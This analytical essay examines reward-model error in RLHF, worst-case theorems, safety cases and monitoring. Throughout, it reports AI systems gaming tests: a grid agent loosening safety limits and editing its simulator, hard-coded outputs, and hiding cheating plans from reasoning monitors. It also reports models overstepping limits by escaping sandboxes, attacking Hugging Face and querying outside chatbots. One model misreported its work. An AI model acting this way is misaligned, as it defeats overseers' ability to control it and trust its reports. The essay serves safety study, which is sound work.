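A better ranking can also bring little benefit if developers have to turn it into scores. Generative reward models write out a judgement in words before they give a verdict. *RRC* (2026) compares one with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but using its scores in reinforcement learning brought only a marginal improvement. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a language model consult reference answers, follow checklists and run code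 before it judges an answer. They report better results than ordinary language-model judges in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. These checks can correct a wrong score for a mathematical proof or a computer program, but many chatbot requests have no reference answer and no runnable test.

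## Whether the worst case describes trained reward models

Developers train their reward model, usually by adjusting a pretrained language model, rather than picking an arbitrary one within the error limit. A model trained this way tends to give similar scores to similar answers. Training may therefore never produce a reward model that scores everything perfectly except harmful answers with cat emojis, even if such a model is mathematically possible. In that case, the theorems of Fluri and colleagues would be correct, but developers could learn little from them about real RLHF.

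This objection makes three claims: the theorems allow for any reward model within the error limit, training produces only some of these, and the dangerous ones are not among them. The first follows from the definition of a safe distribution, and hardly anyone doubts that training favours some functions over others. The disagreement is about whether training avoids the dangerous reward models.

Fluri and colleagues concede that "deep learning is known for performing better than the worst-case in many settings" and expect the same of reward learning. They also leave open how many of the errors seen in practice come from the failures they analyse.

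An example shows how generalisation could remove the worst case. The earlier chatbot receives only dangerous requests, and the true reward is 1 for refusals and 0 for harmful answers. Refusals and harmful answers both come in many styles. Harmful answers make up 1% of the data in every style, but one style is so rare that harmful answers in it have a total probability of 10^−9. If the reward model can give each combination of content and style its own score, it can rate harmful answers in the rare style as highly as refusals and still have an expected error of only 10^−9.

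Now suppose the reward model must add a content score to a style score. A refusal and a harmful answer in the rare style then get the same style score, so the harmful answer can come first only if the reward model scores harmful content at least as highly as refusals. This mistake affects every style and requires an expected error of at least 0.01, which is ten million times larger. Real neural networks are not this simple, but restricting how a reward model generalises can matter more than adding a lot of data.

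### What the theorem about RLHF leaves open

Fluri and colleagues ask whether the biases of particular learning algorithms might invalidate their concerns. They answer for RLHF that "at least for this specific framework, this is not the case", citing their theorem about RLHF with a KL penalty.

That theorem covers training on comparisons, answers from the reference policy and the KL penalty, so it shows that these features of RLHF are not enough to make the data safe. But it proves only that a bad reward model exists among those that predict people's choices accurately enough. It makes no assumption about neural networks or the algorithm that trains them. In the example with content and style scores, the bad reward model might score each combination separately, which the restricted model cannot do.

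The reply therefore answers the objection with respect to the data, the training objective and the penalty, but not generalisation. Fluri and colleagues come close to saying this when they call the biases of particular algorithms the most promising topic for future work.

The objection is also incomplete, because it has to show that training makes reward models generalise well, not just in some particular way. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently when the inputs change, a problem called underspecification. So the training data alone don't determine how a reward model will score unfamiliar answers.

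### Reward models on reworded answers

The reWordBench study provides some of the most direct evidence. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on altered versions of the answer pairs in RewardBench. The 28 kinds of change included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The changes were meant to preserve which answer was better, although this isn't guaranteed for automatic paraphrases and translations.

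All the reward models were brittle, and in many cases accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Large models lost about as much accuracy as small ones. Among the seven reward models that give numerical scores, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues chose these changes by hand, without tailoring them to any model, and expect tailored changes to do more damage. Some changes left most rankings intact but altered the scores drastically, which measuring accuracy would not reveal.

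The same study provides evidence for the objection. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, and it also became more consistent under other kinds of change, which it had not seen in training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost under changes other than paraphrasing.

| Test pairs | Ordinary training | Training for consistent scores |
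|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 16.6 |

The new reward model improved on reasoning even though its training data did not specifically include mathematics or programming. In the safety category, it was more consistent but not more accurate. Across all changes, it ranked 73.1% of the altered safety pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary reward model. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

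These error rates make it hard to argue that smooth generalisation protects trained reward models from mistakes on unusual answers. An ordinary reward model misranked about a quarter of the altered safety pairs, even though most of the changes were mild. But misranking one pair does not mean that the harmful answer outscores every acceptable one. If a reward model prefers a harmful answer to one badly worded refusal, a policy can still earn a higher score with a well-worded refusal.

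### Whether errors shrink with scale

If larger reward models made fewer mistakes of every kind, the worst case might become less relevant over time. Some results point in this direction. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) finds that the loss on held-out data falls as a power law as models grow. In *WorldPM* (2025), models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters became better with more training data at recognising answers that contained factual errors, were incomplete or strayed off topic. On some other tests, more data did not reduce the loss.

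Larger reward models don't always perform better. *RM-R1* (2025) points to two families of ordinary reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed versions with 20 or 27 billion. The paper's own reward models, which reason in words before judging, improved on average over three benchmarks as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Loss that follows a power law can also fall slowly. If it were inversely proportional to the 0.1th power of model size, for example, halving it would take a model about 1,000 times larger, and reducing it by a factor of a million would take one 10^60 times larger. The loss on held-out data is also an average, so it can fall without improvement on a rare harmful style. The tests with flawed answers are more relevant, but they measure how well a reward model recognises mistakes that researchers inserted, not how it scores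 answers that a policy finds by searching for high scores.

### Between the average and the worst case

An ordinary test measures how a trained reward model scores typical answers. The theorems are about the most harmful reward model that could pass such a test. RLHF is between these two cases, because its reward model is a typical product of training, but RLHF trains the policy toward the answers that the reward model scores highest.

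The gap can be large in both directions. Suppose a reward model scores N equally likely answers, and its errors are independent, normally distributed and average 1% of the reward range in size. The table compares the expected largest overestimate with the largest possible with the same average error, both as multiples of the reward range.

| Number of answers | Expected largest overestimate | Largest possible overestimate |
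|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.09 | 10 billion |

With a million answers, a policy could exploit an overestimate about six times the average error. That is large enough to matter, but far smaller than the overestimate in the worst case, where all of the error falls on one answer.

A trained reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent across answers. If it overrates a whole style, a policy can find the mistake more easily because every answer in that style shares it. But a model that scores similar answers alike has fewer separate chances to make an extreme mistake. Which effect is larger depends on the reward model, so developers have to search for bad answers that it scores highly to find out.

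*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) automates this search. It trains a policy to produce unusual answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The method keeps answers on which the models disagree much more than on ordinary answers, and retrains the reward model on them. This can correct mistakes that random sampling would almost never find. But if both reward models overrate a harmful answer, the search is not designed to select it.

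*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a proof in which the reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. A policy could not exploit this reward model on average, because the expected true reward of whatever answer it chooses equals that answer's expected score. An answer that appears in no comparison gets the average score, so it cannot rank first by accident.

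In the cleaning example, such a reward model would give answer C a middling score if the data never included it, and the policy would choose A. The objection depends on reward models generalising this way. But computing the expected true reward requires correct assumptions about which true rewards are likely, and ordinary training does not ensure that a neural network's scores reflect such assumptions. The equality also holds only on average over those possible true rewards, so an individual choice can still turn out badly.

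### Catastrophe without an adversarial reward model

Even this ideal reward model does not remove the danger described in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent whose learned reward depends only on outcomes. The designer fixes this reward before the agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected learned reward. The result concerns the average over random true rewards and environments. It applies to every way of constructing the learned reward, so it doesn't depend on training picking an especially bad one.

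The argument requires a large gap between incompetent behaviour and competent pursuit of the wrong goal, much like the gap between baseline value and orthogonal value. An untrained robot falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective might make the world uninhabitable for people. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two cases.

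To keep expected performance at or above this threshold V, the learned reward must contain a certain amount of information about the true reward. The lower bound, in bits, is

information ≥ (1 / p) × d(V ‖ v),

where

d(V ‖ v) = V × log₂(V / v) + (1 − V) × log₂[(1 − V) / (1 − v)].

Here v is the average true reward from competently pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The attainability p is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. If p differs between outcomes, the bound uses the highest value.

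Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each is safe with some small probability and attainable with probability p, all independently. This is like dealing the outcomes at random into 1/p piles, one of which the environment then makes attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the learned reward has to rank a safe outcome highest in almost every pile. The designer needs separate information about each pile, because knowing which outcomes are safe in one reveals nothing about the others.

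Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the agent should reach a safe outcome 90% of the time. In the toy case, v is the share of safe outcomes, so each pile requires about 17.5 bits. If every outcome were attainable, there would be only one pile and 17.5 bits could be enough. If one outcome in a billion is attainable, the learned reward needs at least 17.5 billion bits. A comparison label provides at most one bit, so learning from comparisons alone would take billions of them, provided the choice of pairs doesn't reveal anything about the true reward.

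A designer can't always see in advance which outcomes will matter. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with the coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and success in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading passes a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that the tests still succeed. The learned reward rises while a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The designer could forbid these changes after discovering them, but could not list every similar failure beforehand.

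The result and the ideal reward model in the previous section seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions about unfamiliar options. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* assumes that an answer outside the data is on average as good as one from the reference policy, while Marklund and colleagues assume that an unfamiliar outcome is on average much worse than the baseline. Their assumption seems more plausible for an agent that can reorganise a power grid than for a chatbot that stays close to its usual answers.

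### How much the information bound depends on its assumptions

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate is probably too high. By their own calculation, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on the share of outcomes that are safe, not on the length of a full description. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying one takes about 20 bits, and it would take a terabyte only if the share were about 2^(−8 trillion).

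Reward models also get information from sources other than comparison labels. Developers usually build them from language models that have learned a great deal about human preferences from ordinary text, and this information counts toward the bound too. A 7-billion-parameter model can store about 112 billion bits, so a requirement of 17.5 billion bits is demanding but not obviously impossible, whereas a requirement of billions of terabytes would obviously be impossible.

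The most doubtful assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If a blackout in one city is bad, a blackout in the next city is probably bad too, but under this assumption the designer would have to convey each fact separately. The objection about generalisation also applies here, because a reward model that generalises well already contains information about outcomes that nobody has labelled.

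Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which divides outcomes into known groups that each have a single reward. The rewards of different groups are independent. The bound keeps the same form, but p becomes the probability that the agent can reach a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that this may hardly help. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than one of its members.

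This conclusion depends on how the outcomes within a group are related. Suppose each group contains a billion outcomes, and each is attainable with a one-in-a-billion probability, independently of the others. The agent then has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one outcome in a given group. The factor 1/p falls from a billion to about 1.6, and the information required in the toy case falls from 17.5 billion bits to about 28. Independence within groups is also unrealistic, and the real factor could lie almost anywhere between these extremes. The theorem also excludes generalisation between groups, so a broad principle such as "do not disable safety equipment" can't count towards many groups at once.

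The fixed objective matters for a similar reason. If the designer could give feedback after learning which pile of outcomes was attainable, they would not need to plan for the other piles. Marklund and colleagues accept that a fixed objective is not the best approach and suggest learning preferences continually.

The worst case also assumes an extremely capable agent that knows the environment fully and finds the best policy for its learned reward. Today's systems often stop training early and then run with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such systems do not explicitly optimise an objective once deployed, and leave open when they are safe. The worst case describes an ordinary chatbot even less well, because the chatbot's reward model mostly scores the text of an answer rather than what happens after the user acts on it.

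### Why limited optimisation can still help

A learned reward that would be catastrophic under full optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information a designer can provide about the true reward, some combination of learned reward and level of optimisation gives better expected performance than the baseline. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

The agent starts with a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. A KL penalty keeps it close to this starting point. Optimisation pressure is the inverse of the penalty weight λ, so zero pressure leaves the agent where it started. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others.

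The proof uses a learned reward equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise, where η is a small positive number. Making η smaller reduces the information in the learned reward. As the pressure rises from zero, expected performance initially increases at a rate of

η × average variance of the starting policies' true values.

The noise does not appear in this formula because it is as likely to raise the reward of a bad policy as that of a good one. The signal is weak but consistently gives better policies higher rewards, so a small amount of optimisation helps. For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and η is 0.5, performance initially rises by 0.005 per unit of pressure. Under stronger pressure, the agent increasingly selects outcomes because noise raised their reward, and the gain can disappear.

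This is consistent with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop optimising. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable learned reward exists. RLHF may not produce it, and the gain may be tiny. The proof also assumes that errors are independent of the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think is false for real reward models. If a reward model systematically gives higher scores to a harmful style that the starting policy already uses, even slight optimisation can make the policy worse.

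## What follows for high-stakes deployment

Fluri and colleagues hold that an AI system needs "some minimal guarantees" of safety before anyone deploys it where it can do real harm. Reward learning can rarely provide a worst-case guarantee at a feasible level of error, which they take as weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

This conclusion does not follow from the theorems alone. It also depends on the guarantee coming from the reward model's accuracy, although developers might obtain one by testing or containing the finished system, and on current techniques being similar to those in the theorems. Fluri and colleagues refer to "basic techniques" near the start of their summary and "current techniques" at the end, but developers now combine several kinds of reward.

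A worst-case theorem is weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes deployment, because it mainly removes one possible reason for confidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the techniques are ready, and that a general proof of safety at a feasible error would exist with a probability of 20% if the techniques are ready and 5% if they are not. Learning that no such proof exists should lower their estimate only to about 46%. Someone whose confidence came mostly from low test error should lower their estimate much more.

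### High and low stakes

A setting is low-stakes if people can absorb any single failure and correct the system before failures add up, and high-stakes if one failure, or a handful, could do severe and irreversible damage. OpenAI uses a similar test to decide which dangerous capabilities to track. Among other criteria, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the risk to be severe and "instantaneous or irremediable".

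Suppose a chatbot fails severely in one answer per million and gives ten million answers a day. It then fails ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year.

A company can recover from a chatbot's abusive replies. Users complain, people label the bad replies, and the company retrains the chatbot. If this takes a week, about 70 people receive abuse. The new labels cover the answers the policy now gives, so its drift from the original data does limited damage. Retraining doesn't settle whether the labels express what people want, but Fluri and colleagues set that question aside. Their results therefore matter most when the stakes are high.

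If a failure is an answer that helps someone kill many people, correcting the chatbot afterwards is too late. To have a 99% chance of getting through a year without a failure, the chatbot would need a failure rate below about 3 in a trillion answers. By the 3/n rule, developers would have to check about 1.1 trillion answers without finding a failure to show that the rate is this low, and the chatbot would take 300 years to give that many.

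Limiting how far the policy moves does not solve this problem, because even best-of-16 sampling could raise severe failures from ten to 160 a day.

Some harms are neither clearly low-stakes nor clearly high-stakes. *low vs high stakes alignment*, by awestover, considers a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, none of which is harmful in itself. Each one looks low-stakes, but together they lead to something irreversible. One option is to count every precondition as a small harm, so that developers correct the system after the first few. This works only if developers recognise the preconditions.

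OpenAI encountered a milder version of this problem with a model that works on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which each of the model's steps could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the result. The company therefore built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

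### Safety without a proof about training

Engineers in other fields also have to show that dangerous systems are safe enough to use, and they often do so with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can draw on tests, safeguards and monitoring, so it does not need a theorem about how the system learned.

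Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the number of tests developers need. The table continues the example of the chatbot with ten severe failures a day. Each monitor blocks 99.9% of those failures.

| Safeguards | Severe failures that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 10 a day |
| One monitor | About 4 a year |
| Two monitors with independent mistakes | About 1 in 270 years |
| Two monitors that share half of their mistakes | About 2 a year |

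To show that a monitor misses at most 0.1% of failures, developers need to test it on about 3,000 known failures and find that it catches every one. With two independent monitors, they could therefore support a claim about failures as rare as one answer in a trillion with a few million tests instead of trillions.

Most of this gain depends on the monitors making independent mistakes. Two monitors based on the same language model might both miss a harmful answer in an unfamiliar style. Developers could avoid assuming independence by testing the second monitor only on failures that the first one missed. But if the first monitor misses one failure in 1,000, they would need 3 million known failures to collect 3,000 misses.

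The speed of monitoring matters too. After the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

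In an hour, the example chatbot would give more than 400,000 answers and have about a one-in-three chance of another severe failure. Responding within an hour may be fast enough to deal with abusive replies, but for irreversible harm, a safeguard has to block the answer or action before it takes effect.

### What OpenAI's guidelines ask for

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

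Under the training guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a task to get a high score. They should review the training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders that score the agent's work to penalise attempts to exploit the task. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress.

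Other guidelines are precautions in case alignment training fails. Developers should attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find weaknesses, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and monitor training live. The monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically before the run causes harm.

The guidelines also cover decisions by staff. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among those who must approve a run. The guidelines include a procedure for dissent, investigations of the causes of incidents, and public disclosure afterwards.

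These requirements are more modest than a bound on reward error. Developers must look for mistakes in graders and limit the consequences of those they miss. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer who met all of them would still need a separate argument that the finished model is safe for a particular high-stakes use.

### Whether anyone can write a convincing safety case

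Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies were under pressure to continue, so they might approve dangerous models. He also argues that a safety case for deployment can come too late, because someone could steal a dangerous model that its developer never released. He would prefer legal limits on AI research now, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

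This objection partly supports the demand for guarantees. If a safety case consists of informal judgements, its writers can argue for whatever conclusion they need. A mathematical guarantee is harder to manipulate, although someone still has to check that its assumptions hold. Westover's forecast that auditors would give in is plausible, but it concerns how institutions would behave and does not show that a rigorous safety case is impossible.

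*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) identifies a technical difficulty in making safety cases. Safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then state the conditions under which the system will operate. They usually consider harm from intended use, not adversarial use. A general-purpose chatbot accepts any text as a prompt, so its operating conditions are hard to state. Jailbreaks are adversarial use, so a safety case that followed the usual practice would leave out the failures Fluri and colleagues hope to explain.

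Developers can make the problem easier by narrowing what the system does. A system that only sorts a hospital's appointment requests into ten categories has ten possible outputs, and its developers can test each of them thousands of times. A jailbreak can at worst put a request in the wrong category. The smallest probability in the data can then be about one in ten instead of 10^−470, and even the strict error bound becomes feasible. A company that wants to sell a general assistant can't use this approach.

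Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's list is a large improvement on current practice, but he doesn't think carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count an attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give developers far more data for estimating rare failures. If safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, there are about a thousand attempts for every one that gets through.

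*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) also finds that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now emerge during development. Safety cases show that a guarantee need not be based on reward error, but they are therefore not yet a complete alternative for the most capable models.

### Rewards other than learned preferences

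The theorems would also matter less if developers stopped relying on a learned estimate of people's preferences. Training already includes tasks with checkable answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI has added controls during reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI also found that its long-running model failed to retain instructions over time, and that training it to retain them kept it aligned for longer.

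Much of the mathematics still applies to such training. The general theorems require only a function that scores answers and a limit on its average error, so the scores can come from human comparisons, a computer program or another language model. The theorem about RLHF with a KL penalty is narrower, because it measures error by how well the reward model predicts people's choices.

An automatic test might run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs. On a hard task, honest attempts might pass 20% of the time, while one attempt in 10,000 stores the expected outputs and returns them without solving the task. This trick always passes, although its true reward is 0. The test's expected error is 0.0001, but the trick receives five times the average reward of an honest attempt, so training reinforces it. A policy that always used the trick would have a regret of 1.

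Fluri and colleagues show that some bad scoring function is within the error limit. This worst-case argument is also less worrying with an automatic test, because developers know exactly which function they have. They can read its code, look for ways to cheat, and add inputs that the agent has not seen. But a test of a program's outputs does not measure whether a chatbot's advice is kind or whether an agent should have asked for permission.

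For such questions, developers can give a language model written principles and let it grade the answers. A rule against helping people build weapons "in any language or style" covers every style without an example of each. If the grader applied the rule reliably, the argument about a hundred harmful styles would fail. But the grader has to recognise when an unusual answer breaks the rule, and it may miss a rare style even if its average error is small. If developers know only that average, the theorems apply to the grader just as they do to an ordinary reward model.

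How developers combine the scores also matters. Suppose an ordinary reward model and a model with written principles should each give a refusal 1 and a harmful answer 0, but the ordinary one mistakenly gives 5 to harmful answers with cat emojis. If developers add the scores, such an answer gets 5 and the refusal gets only 2. If they use the lower of the two scores, the harmful answer gets 0 and the refusal gets 1. A harmful answer then beats the refusal only if both models overrate it. The drawback is that a good answer also gets a low score if either model underrates it.

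One of OpenAI's guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because monitors check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. If training penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without writing down its plan. The monitor would then resemble a reward model that was accurate on the original data but not on the new policy's answers. Keeping the monitor out of the training objective helps its test results remain informative.

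### Whether reward error explains the failures of 2026

A failure counts as an error-regret mismatch only if the reward used in training was accurate on average but overrated the bad behaviour, and optimisation moved the policy towards that behaviour. A harmful action alone does not establish any of these conditions.

OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around its sandbox. Rewards for finishing tasks may have encouraged this, which would be a reward error. Alternatively, the model may have lost track of its instructions, which can happen even if training would have penalised it for breaking a restriction. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It replayed some of the earlier cases with new safeguards,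 which caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all the missed actions to be low in severity.

The attack on Hugging Face also happened while a model was trying to complete a task. If training had rewarded success regardless of the means, reward error could have contributed. Whether or not it did, the harm required weak containment, because the model had to leave its sandbox to attack another company. OpenAI responded by changing its alignment training, monitoring and security. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. This broad response is sensible, but it does not show which cause mattered most.

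On 20 September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This could be a clear example of reward error, because outside help could have raised the agent's score if the grader saw only the final answer. Investigators could compare the score for that attempt with the score the developers would have given after seeing every step. They could also check whether similar attempts became more common during training. A rise would suggest that the reward reinforced them, while a constant rate would suggest that the agent had learned the behaviour earlier.

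Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

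Reward error may well have played a role. If a grader accepts an agent's false report of success, it rewards the agent for lying. OpenAI also hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests that it considers the problem fixable at that stage. The failures in the theorems can stay hidden because they are rare in the data, but the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were common enough for ordinary tests to find them before release. The case is therefore evidence that alignment training can go wrong and that testing can catch some of the resulting problems.

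Developers may pause for reasons other than failure. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and said it had decided to do so independently of any safety incidents.

The most direct support for Fluri and colleagues' conclusion comes from a developer's own assessment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". This concerns models OpenAI has trained, so it is stronger evidence about current techniques than a theorem about possible reward models, but it does not confirm that reward error is the reason alignment cannot be fully relied on.

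OpenAI has responded by lowering the stakes of training. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in several ways, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to IT之家, a central control can stop further outputs from research work within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A mistake by a contained model is easier to absorb and correct than the same mistake by a model with access to other companies' systems.

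Containment becomes less useful when people want the model to do real work. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. As the model gains access, the company relies less on sandboxes and more on alignment and system-level controls. A person can read each email a chatbot drafts before sending it. But an agent that operates a power grid has to be able to change the grid, and if it acts faster than people can review its decisions, people have to rely on its alignment and on automatic safeguards.

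OpenAI therefore has to measure alignment as well as containment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring in training and deployment, and audits in which someone searches for bad behaviour. The audits are the most relevant to rare failures. But an audit that finds nothing does not yield a failure rate as a random sample does, because nobody knows how likely the audit was to find a failure that existed.

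In December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman also warn that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, a guarantee of low regret would not be enough to ensure human control of the most capable systems, even with a perfect reward model.
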